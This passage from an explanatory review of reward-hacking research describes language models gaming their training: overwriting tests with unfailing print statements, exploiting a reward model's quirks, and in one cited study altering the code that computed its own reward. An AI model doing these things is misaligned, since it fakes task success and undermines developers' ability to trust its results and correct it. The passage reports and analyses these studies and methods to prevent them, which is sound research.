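The models trained on the reward model alone ended with higher scores from that reward model and lower scores on the benchmarks. Dynalize reduced the decline after the peak by about 60% in both tasks but did not stop it. Even at step 200, its models scored above the best checkpoints from the other runs, so it also did better than stopping those runs early would have.

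The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models grade the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's advantage was at least as large with each of them as with the original grader. The researchers did not repeat this check for the stories.

Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, the "Okay" habit grew in the same way until a penalty for that specific habit took effect. The system can't prevent a fault from first appearing, because it has to detect the fault in several rollouts before it can respond.

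New faults kept appearing throughout training. Dynalize added 20 different penalties in the counselling run, the first at step 5 and the last at step 187. It added 15 in the story run, the last at step 180. The most common faults never disappeared. The final counselling model still triggered between one and two penalties per reply on average, compared with more than four for the model trained without the penalties.

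Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself, using the list of faults. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a good reply without the faults beat a reply with at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on a test set, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. When they trained a new policy on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the new policy learned mostly different habits from those in the first run. A fixed penalty can cause the same displacement, but here it followed a repair of the whole reward model, aimed at 20 known faults at once.

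### Cheating that stops and comes back

In these examples, behaviour improves and then declines. Cheating can also seem to disappear and then return in a more effective form. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed this in two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. As in Wong and colleagues' task, the models wrote programs, earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and could overwrite the tests. Nothing in Wu and Tang's prompt suggested doing so.

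For about the first ten steps, in many rollouts the models tried to cheat and failed. They replaced the tests with new ones that still made real checks, and their own programs could not pass them. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly stopped cheating and tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to overwriting the tests, but now they replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. The same three phases appeared in all five runs of each model. After training, Phi cheated in 99.9% of attempts when given the chance, and Llama in 78.9%.

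Wu and Tang traced the return of cheating to the models earning too little reward from honest solutions. When given easier problems, Phi never went back to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step, and cheating returned sooner when the limit was lower.

They then tried to suppress the cheating. They used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to find a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward of rollouts that scored high on it. The better of two versions lowered the cheating rate to 24.9% for Phi and 15.1% for Llama. With a penalty from an outside language model, which was asked only whether a rollout seemed to exploit the tests, the rates were 31.6% for Phi and 23.6% for Llama. Both methods greatly reduced cheating,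 but the models still cheated in a substantial share of attempts.

### Looking for the turn in the model's weights

Some researchers hope to detect such a turn from how training changes the model's weights. At any point in training, the total change to a block of weights can be split into separate directions, ranked by size. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Large Language Models* that the largest direction accounts for over 99% of the gains in reasoning from reinforcement learning. This direction also changes in nearly a straight line during training, so early checkpoints can be used to predict later ones. The researchers suggest that a departure from the line might serve as an early warning, but they leave this question for future work.

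Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the idea in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths problems, with and without a loophole that let it earn reward dishonestly, and compared the main direction of change at step 20 with the one at step 80. The average similarity (1 means identical) was around 0.8 without the loophole and about 0.2 lower with it, and some layers in the run with the loophole fell below 0.1.

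This is not yet an early warning. In the ordinary run with the loophole, the proxy reward had levelled off near 0.9 by about step 50, so a comparison with step 80 detects the change in direction only after the cheating has taken over. The researchers would need to show that the direction changes beforehand.

Deng and colleagues also used the directions to constrain training. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which the weights changed, and then restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. After two passes through the data, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with zero for ordinary training and for two other stabilising methods. Restricting training to a single direction prevented cheating for all 400 steps of the experiment, but with five or ten directions, cheating began after about 200. The method also needs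 clean examples, which developers may lack for the tasks where they most distrust the reward.

### How early a developer can judge a correction

In Wu and Tang's main runs, cheating fell sharply for about 15 steps even though nobody had corrected the reward. A developer who had added a weak penalty at the start and checked at step 20 would probably have credited the penalty for the drop.

The models stopped cheating because they were bad at it, but the reward still favoured successful cheating, so the fall in cheating was temporary. A program that compiles but fails the tests receives 0.5, and so does a failed cheat. If the model solves 10% of the problems, an honest attempt averages 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8, which is more than a failed cheat receives. A successful cheat receives 3.5, which honest attempts could average only if the model solved every problem.

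A second run without the correction would reveal the mistake, because cheating would fall in that run too. Developers can also write a successful cheat by hand and score it with the new reward. If it still scores higher than a typical honest attempt, the incentive to cheat remains, even if the model rarely cheats now. This test works only for cheats the developers have thought of. To catch others, they have to keep measuring the behaviour without relying on the reward until the planned training ends, and measure again if they later train for longer.

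## Why earlier training makes corrections slow and partial

Even a new reward that ranks every behaviour correctly can take a long time to change a model. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's existing behaviour and strengthens only behaviour the model produces during training. Earlier training therefore affects how quickly a correction works and how much of the fault remains when training stops.

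### Why rare behaviour is slow to teach

Suppose a model gives one of two answers, and the better one earns *D* more than the other. If the model gives the better answer with probability *p*, that answer scores (1 − *p*)*D* above average. With a step size of 1, the rule for a single training step raises its logit by *D* × *p* × (1 − *p*) and lowers the other logit by the same amount, so the gap between the logits grows by twice that. The softmax turns a small change in the gap into a change in *p* that is *p*(1 − *p*) times as large. Multiplying the two gives

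growth of *p* per step ≈ 2*D* × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

The *p* is squared because rarity slows learning in two ways. The model seldom samples a rare answer, and raising that answer's logit barely changes a probability near zero. With *D* = 1, an answer the model gives half the time gains 12.5 percentage points per step, while one it gives 1% of the time gains 0.02 points.

Adding up the steps needed to get from *p* to 50% gives

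steps ≈ [1/*p* − 1/(1 − *p*) + 2 log((1 − *p*)/*p*)] / 2*D*

For a rare answer this is close to 1/(2*Dp*), so an answer ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to teach. The table compares this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the logit of the example answer by 1 − *p* at each step, even if the model would almost never give that answer itself.

| Starting rate of the better answer | Steps to 50% with a reward | Steps to 50% with SFT |
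|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6/*D* | 1.5 |
| 1% | 54/*D* | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 506/*D* | 4.0 |

The step counts depend on the step size, so only their ratios are a guide to real training. Granite abstained on maths problems 0.03% of the time, and the formula gives a wait about 250 times as long from that rate as from 10%. This may explain why Jha and colleagues had to teach the model to abstain by example first.

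The formula describes the average update, but real training samples small groups of attempts, so these figures change in practice. If the better answer has a probability of 0.1%, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will contain it, and the model learns nothing from the other groups.

GRPO also usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With only two possible rewards, this cancels *D*, so a small gap has as much effect as a large one. In very large groups, the three waits in the table would shrink to about 2.7, 10 and 32 steps. The improvement is much smaller in groups of eight. The division roughly triples the advantage of a single success, from 0.875 to 2.65, but groups with any success are just as rare as before.

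Real language models show the same difficulty. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected update from a prompt shrinks towards zero as the rewards for the model's answers become more similar, even if those rewards are all poor. They say this is likely when training tries to reverse an existing behaviour, because the model rarely produces anything else.

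They tested this on GPT-2 and T5, two small older models, with seven sets of writing and question-answering tasks. Three of the sets contained many prompts on which the model's answers all earned about the same low reward. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts much less than on others, whereas SFT improved rewards more evenly across prompts. Raising the learning rate or making the model's answers more random did not solve the problem, but a short phase of SFT before reinforcement learning helped. For some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them.

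### Why the last traces of a fault remain

The growth formula is the same if *p* and 1 − *p* change places. Reducing a fault from 50% to 1% therefore takes as long as raising a good answer from 1% to 50%. Once the fault is rare, its residual rate after *t* steps is roughly

residual rate ≈ 1/(2*Dt*)

To halve the residual rate, developers have to double the total length of training. With *D* = 1, the fault rate falls from 50% to 10% in 6.6 steps, but another 6.6 steps only bring it down to 4.6%. It reaches 1% after 54 steps, 0.5% after 105 and 0.1% after 506.

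Progress slows as faulty answers become rare. When nearly every answer is good, the average reward is close to the reward for a good answer, so another good answer scores barely above average and does little to change the model. A faulty answer still scores far below average, but the model hardly ever gives one. In the business-plan example, flattery fell from 70% to 49% in two steps. By this formula, it would take about 56 steps to reach 1% and 508 to reach 0.1%.

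This fault would eventually disappear with enough training, unlike one that a KL penalty preserves, but developers stop long before then. A weak correction also takes longer. If the new reward favours the better answer by only 0.1, every figure is ten times as large.

Normalised rewards also help when the fault is already rare. In very large groups, the residual rate would fall as 1/*t*², so halving it would take only 41% more training in total. In groups of eight, the rate goes back to falling as 1/*t* once the fault is rare, because most groups then contain no faults. SFT was much faster at teaching a rare answer, but it has no such advantage here, because its remaining errors also fall as 1/*t* when the example answer becomes nearly certain.

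### When two behaviours earn the same reward

Many behaviours make no difference to the reward. For instance, a program that checks code gives the same score whether or not the model explains what it wrote. Training with the policy gradient still exaggerates such habits.

*Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (July 2026), a post from the AI safety research group Geodesic, explains why. Two behaviours with the same reward have the same advantage, but the one-step rule multiplies advantage by probability, so the more likely behaviour gets the larger increase in probability.

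As an invented example, suppose a model fails 70% of its programming tasks. It solves 20% without explaining its code and 10% with an explanation. Every solution earns 1 and every failure 0. Following the average updates gives these results:

| | Fails | Solves without explaining | Solves and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| When failures reach 10% | 10% | 75% | 15% |
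| When failures reach 1% | 1% | 92.5% | 6.5% |

Unexplained solutions start out twice as common as explained ones and end up about 14 times as common, although the reward never favoured them. A developer who looked only at the final model might search the reward for a preference it does not contain.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only how often it uses each one. Policies that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear. When two policies tie for the highest reward and one is likelier, the ratio of its probability to the other's always increases.

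Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the less likely of the tied policies disappears completely. In their model it does, because the logits always have the same sum. As the losing policies' logits fall without limit, some other logit must rise without limit, and the proof rules this out for every policy except the one that started out most likely. But the effect depends on the training rule. Under natural gradient ascent, a variant that corrects for how the softmax distorts distances between policies, the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded policies stays fixed.

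Chance also affects the result when training uses samples. Geodesic ran simulations in which two equally rewarded behaviours started out equally likely. Each run came to favour one of them, depending on what the model happened to try early on. The outcomes varied more with small batches and large steps. A developer who repeats a training run with the same reward could therefore get a model with different habits.

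### A better-paid cheat that starts out rare

The starting point also matters when the rewards differ. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, so honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, while cheating always earns 1. The model learns to cheat if honest work and cheating start out equally likely, but it first learns to work honestly if cheating starts out rare.

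In this model the honest policy does not last. Once nearly every attempt is honest, the choice is between two behaviours whose rewards differ by 0.2, and the formula for rare behaviour applies to the cheat. The cheat would take about 270 steps to grow from 1% to half of all attempts, and about 2,530 steps from 0.1%. Making the cheat rarer before reinforcement learning delays its growth roughly in proportion, but only changing the rewards removes the incentive to cheat.

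The delay is less certain with sampling. Some simulated runs that should have stayed honest for their planned length sampled the cheat early and learned it. Geodesic warns that none of these toy models, which have only three possible actions and a single task, proves that language models behave the same way.

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that behave much like their mixture. They trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After SFT, the model answered as each character about half the time.

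The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model began answering as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. When the same questions were labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, but the reward had selected a policy of refusing.

Another experiment resembles repeated correction. The researchers built a model with three policies, each of which answered questions dated up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. At first the model used the 2024 policy 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on questions from 2026 then made the 2026 policy dominant. Each round fixed the refusals it targeted, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero.

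The researchers had trained these models to refuse, so the experiments cannot measure how often such patterns arise naturally. They do show that a correction can succeed completely on the training tasks without removing the rule that caused the fault.

### Goals that outlast their reward

In the experiments with Alice and Bob, the researchers built the competing policies by hand. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for lasting effects of ordinary rewards. They trained small neural networks to find objects in mazes, then changed the object that earned the reward.

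The main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve learned to find one kind of object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 went on to a second stage with a new goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other move. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects. They used 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

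The agents kept values from the first stage of training after the goal changed. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought out blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on red crosses. Agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern on average. The second reward taught the new goal, but the mazes in that stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agents were never trained to stop seeking them.

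Old values could also prevent new ones from forming. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than one trained on red crosses alone. The first agent could already find the crosses by looking for something red, so it had little need to learn their shape.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which training raises the values of the goal's features until together they reach a fixed level. In a simplified version, set that level at 1 and suppose that all features are equally easy to learn:

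| Feature | After red diamonds | After red diamonds, then red crosses | After red crosses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the goal changes to red crosses, red already supplies half the required value. Training splits the other half between red and cross and leaves the value of diamond unchanged. The simplified agent would then pursue red crosses reliably, but in a maze with a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would prefer the diamond.

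The full model estimates how easily agents pick up each feature, because the real agents learned shapes more easily than colours, and crosses most easily of all. Fitted to a larger set of 298 agents, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 88% of clear cases. A version that used only the latest training stage was correct in 77%, and one that used both stages but ignored their order was correct in 87%. The order of training therefore mattered much less than whether an agent had ever trained on a goal.

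The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one run for each training sequence, and the agents were tiny compared with language models. But Brown and Young knew every reward each agent had received, so they could separate the effects of different training stages more cleanly than researchers usually can with a language model.

### Persistence in language models

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* describes an experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers applied SFT with Gemini's usual examples to versions that had only been pre-trained, then compared the results with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

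The two sets of models behaved similarly on most of the safety measures. The tests covered unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also used automatic graders to check replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. They conclude that SFT is a good stage for changing Gemini's behaviour, but do not extend the finding to other companies' models and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

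Readers of the post raised several objections. One suggested that Google might be bad at reinforcement learning for safety, in which case the result would be weak evidence about what a better reward could do. Another asked whether SFT included training on the outputs of a model given special instructions. If an earlier model shaped by rewards wrote some of the examples, part of the effect attributed to SFT would come from the reward. The tests might also miss properties that reinforcement learning changes, and the experiment does not separate the influence of SFT from that of pre-training.

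Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of pre-training directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the training text about AI. For one model, they added invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

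Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. Both then went through the same post-training, using SFT and a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%, so a large difference between the two models remained.

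Early training did not always have the expected lasting effect. Tice and colleagues trained another model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. It was worse than the ordinary model before post-training, at 51%, but better afterwards. One possible reason is that a fault is easier to correct in a model trained on more examples of it. The model trained on good examples became slightly worse during post-training.

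The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, while the test scenarios involved behaviours such as deception and avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A longer or better-targeted correction might therefore have removed more of the difference.

An older study, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), examined a fault that earlier rewards had encouraged. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model altered the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although they had never trained it to do this. A model trained only to be helpful made no such attempt in 100,000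 trials.

The researchers then trained the model not to be sycophantic. Tampering became much less common but did not stop. By the formula, the remaining tampering would be hard to train away directly. Even at the original rate of one trial in 728, only about one in 91 groups of eight attempts would include any tampering.

In 2024, Anthropic stressed that the setting was artificial and made no claim about models in everyday use. Models have since cheated in less contrived training, such as Wu and Tang's programming tasks, where nothing in the prompt suggested cheating. Tice and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly under realistic post-training.

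### When a random reward improves a model

In some cases earlier training has the opposite effect and makes a model improve easily, even with a meaningless reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, about three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

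It is puzzling that random rewards helped the Qwen model, because a random reward is as likely to favour a wrong answer as a right one. On average, every answer has an advantage of zero, so the simple policy gradient does not push the model in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards did not help many models from other families, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, so something about the Qwen model had to be part of the explanation.

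Random rewards can favour what a model already tends to do. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to a detail of GRPO called clipping, which stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, typically about 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token that starts at 90% can never reach it, because its limit would be 108%. The Qwen model often wrote its reasoning as code, without running it, and this tended to help. With spurious rewards, the share of answers written this way rose from 65% to over 90%.

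Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Training might have helped the model recall answers it had already memorised.

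Part of the improvement may also come from starting scores that were measured too low, which can make almost any training look effective. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat format made the Qwen model do much worse, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise found that the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, differed from official or standardised results.

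In *Mirage or Method?* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested when such gains occur. They compared Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on maths and logic puzzles, rewarding correct, random or wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and task | Before training | Correct answers rewarded | Random rewards | Wrong answers rewarded |
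|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen, "operation" puzzles | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama, "operation" puzzles | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Their explanation is that a poor reward can help when the model is already good at the task. They measure how good it is by whether at least one of several attempts succeeds, since a model may often be able to solve a problem without doing so reliably. By this measure, both models were already good at the "operation" puzzles, and both improved with random or wrong rewards. Neither model showed signs of having memorised those puzzles, so the effect does not require memorisation.

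The pattern has exceptions. On another kind of puzzle that suited both models, rewarding wrong answers made both models worse at it. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score on the SynLogic puzzles by 8.7 points, although Qwen had been weak at them. But a correct reward did best in every row of the table and was the only one to produce large gains on unfamiliar tasks.

A more recent experiment suggests that a single score can be a poor guide to how readily a model will improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its early training. Two of them scored 3.5% on invented arithmetic problems. When the researchers rewarded correct answers, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%.

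They also trained two versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of ordinary pre-training and the other from just after the start of mid-training, a later phase with more carefully chosen text. When both were trained on answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models themselves. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the problems were newly generated.

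The results varied widely between runs. In one condition the later version improved from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. A random reward pushes a model in random directions, and some of those happen to help. Anyone who reports only the best run, or trains once and gets lucky, will greatly overestimate the reward's effect.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Chen et al. (2026) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but that this alone does not produce the gains. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

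A model may improve after a change of reward for reasons other than the content of the reward. Developers can test this by training the same model again with random rewards and every other setting the same. In the results from Wu and colleagues, random rewards alone produced 17 points of Qwen's 30-point improvement on MATH-500 and 9 points of its 41-point improvement on the SynLogic puzzles. Random rewards lowered Llama's score on MATH-500, so its 6-point gain with correct rewards depended entirely on the rewards being right.

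These studies measured skill at maths and puzzles, so they do not show that random rewards would reduce flattery or invented facts. A random-reward control would still be useful for studying such faults. For example, it could show how much of GPT-5's fall in sycophancy came from its sycophancy reward.

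## Corrections that change more than the reward

Earlier training can limit what a new reward achieves, so developers sometimes change another part of training instead. They can remove bad examples beforehand, reword the training prompts, or control which of the model's parameters change in response to a bad attempt. In some experiments these methods removed more cheating than a penalty did, but each requires information that developers may not have.

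### Removing bad examples before training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the number puzzle that Ward and colleagues later used to test penalties. A model can pass by solving the puzzle honestly or by altering the test or the puzzle itself. Khalifa and colleagues investigated whether such cheating starts during reinforcement learning or earlier.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a filter kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. O4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and the filter kept those answers too because they passed the test. The cheating answers made up about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200.

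The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did not learn to cheat when the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning alone. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples it still hardly cheated, so a developer who tested it at that point would have found almost nothing wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to 96%.

Khalifa and colleagues then removed every cheating example, repeated the SFT and ran the same reinforcement learning, with the loophole still open. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method they tried on this model.

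A filter that misses some bad examples may achieve much less. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 later cheated about a fifth of the time when 5% of the examples showed cheating, and about half the time at 10% or 20%. Llama 3.2, which is the same size, ended up cheating about 80% of the time in all three cases, though it took longer to reach that rate with fewer bad examples.

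Filtering also can't remove a cheat that a model discovers on its own. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning and no SFT, and two of them learned to cheat. One of the two, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, cheated in about 60% of its attempts, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. Even a model trained on clean examples might therefore find a cheat in a longer training run.

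### Filtering compared with penalties

Khalifa and colleagues also tried penalties on the 7-billion-parameter model, after SFT on the unfiltered examples. An honest solution earned 1, a failure 0 and a cheat 1 − *p*, where *p* was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If the model can solve a share *s* of the puzzles, honest attempts earn *s* on average, so they earn more than cheating when

*s* > 1 − *p*

With the largest penalty, honest work earns more reward than cheating once the model solves over 25% of the puzzles; with the smallest penalty, the threshold is 75%. On puzzles the model can't solve, cheating still earns more than failing, which may be why some cheating remained.

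All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. The true reward kept rising during training, though it did not get as high as in the filtered run. The benefit carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

Warnings in the prompt did more harm. Telling the model not to change the tests also cut cheating below 20%, but the true reward fell to zero with the stricter of two warnings and was near 0.4 with the milder one.

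Penalties seem to work much better here than in the experiments by Ward and colleagues, whose penalised model still cheated in about a quarter of its attempts at the same puzzle. The detectors probably explain most of the difference, although the models differed too. Every cheat in this puzzle involves editing a file, so comparing the files before and after catches them all, whereas Ward and colleagues' detector recognised only one kind of cheat.

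The methods therefore need different information at different times:

| Method | What developers need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the SFT examples | A reliable check that each answer solves the task | Once, before training |
| Penalise cheating | A detector that recognises every kind of cheat | For every rollout |
| Reward true success directly | A reliable check that each answer solves the task | For every rollout |

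Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering when developers can check the examples once, and a penalty otherwise. A slow or expensive check, such as having an expert read each answer, is practical for a few thousand examples but not for the far larger number of rollouts in reinforcement learning.

### Asking for the fault during training

Sometimes developers know that their training examples contain a fault, but finding and removing every case would take too much work. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train on them anyway.

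Suppose the training examples are programs that pass their tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The developer adds a request for hard-coded answers to every training prompt, then fine-tunes the model on these programs. After training, when prompts omit the request, the model hard-codes answers less often than a model fine-tuned on the same programs without the request.

The proposed explanation is that a model that already misbehaves when asked has little to learn from an example of misbehaviour. By the SFT rule, if the model hard-codes answers 2% of the time under the ordinary prompt, an example raises the logit for doing so by 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. If the instruction to hard-code answers raises the rate to 95%, the same example raises the logit by only 0.05. The instruction doesn't make the model a better programmer, so the model can still learn programming from the examples.

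Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four SFT settings. In one, the user's guess at the answer to a maths problem was always right, so the model could learn to agree with users instead of learning maths. Across the settings, inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the wanted skill. It worked better than training normally and then changing only the prompt used afterwards. Irrelevant additions to the training prompts had a much smaller effect, so most of the benefit came from asking for the unwanted behaviour.

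Developers can compare instructions before training by checking how often each makes the original model misbehave. Instructions that produced more misbehaviour generally gave more protection, but Wichers and colleagues warn that the relationship is noisy. They also note that developers have to know in advance which fault to ask for, that the trained model sometimes complied more readily with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

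They also studied only SFT, where the answers are fixed. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to cheat can leave few honest attempts to reinforce. This may explain the results in *Countdown-Code*, where Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation during reinforcement learning. It nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction, but the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered.

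Ward and colleagues found that inoculation reduced cheating on the puzzle but did not eliminate it, even with the best of several prompts. The method relies on the model showing the fault only when prompted to, which isn't guaranteed. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, empty tests spread beyond the prompt that asked for them.

### Storing the fault in parameters that can be deleted

The form of gradient routing that Ward and colleagues propose, called GRAFT, is designed for detectors that miss some kinds of cheating. It has five steps:

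1. Freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new parameters, one permanent and one temporary.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both sets switched on, and reward the attempts without any penalty.
3. When the detector flags an attempt, update only the temporary set, at double strength. When it doesn't, update both sets.
4. Alongside this, train the model with only the permanent set switched on, in a clean environment where it can't cheat.
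5. After training, delete the temporary set.

GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the average that GRPO uses for comparison, so they no longer reduce the credit for honest work. Suppose the detector flags four of eight attempts, and those four each earned a reward of 1. Of the other four, one is an honest solution that earned 1 and three are failures that earned 0. Averaging over all eight gives 0.625, so the honest solution's advantage is 0.375. Averaging over only the four unflagged attempts gives 0.25, so its advantage rises to 0.75.

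In the number puzzle, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts while both sets of parameters were switched on. Once Ward and colleagues deleted the temporary set, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle that offered no way to cheat, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model. The best of the other methods achieved about the same improvement, but every other method that trained on the puzzle left more cheating. The routing was essential, because when the researchers kept both sets but updated both on every attempt, the final model still cheated about 22% of the time.

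Surprisingly, the undetected cheats did not spread, even though each one still updates the permanent set and earns as much as an honest solution. In this puzzle the model rarely tried them, probably because it was already earning the full reward by replacing the test. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some of six smaller tasks the model used undetected cheats throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model that already cheats learns less from each new cheat, or that the temporary set absorbs most of what it learns, but they have little evidence for either.

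The detector can therefore miss whole categories of cheating, but it has to catch at least one kind from which the temporary set can learn something about the rest. If the kinds are too different, the undetected ones will survive the deletion. Ward and colleagues did not test detectors based on language models, although such detectors are more likely to be used in commercial training and make less predictable mistakes.

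The correction also depends on having a clean environment. Ward and colleagues used ordinary programming problems, but acknowledge that developers may struggle to find tasks that are both similar to the real ones and free of loopholes. Leaving out the clean environment made no significant difference in the number puzzle. In the six smaller tasks, however, performance fell almost to zero in two and below the starting model's in another.

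The main GRAFT experiments on the smaller tasks used the original tasks instead of a separate clean environment, and penalised flagged attempts whenever only the permanent set was switched on. That version depends partly on the kind of penalty GRAFT was meant to avoid, although it applies the penalty to a minority of attempts.

Deleting the temporary parameters can also remove useful skills, because those parameters learn from honest attempts too. If the model cheats in every attempt, it has no honest work to learn from. Inoculation carries the same risk in reinforcement learning.

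Ward and colleagues tried a version of GRAFT for SFT on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Half of the examples involved cheating, and the detector had labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. A model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated about 30% of the time under the same prompt. However, refusing to cheat on request is different from not cheating by default, and without the prompt, models trained with most of the methods already cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. The researchers also trained only one model with each method.

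### Keeping the model's reading of the task

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) describes a method that adds a KL penalty to training and uses no detector. The penalty applies only to the text of the prompt. A language model assigns probabilities to the tokens it reads as well as those it writes, so the penalty can keep the prompt's probabilities close to their original values while leaving the answer free to change.

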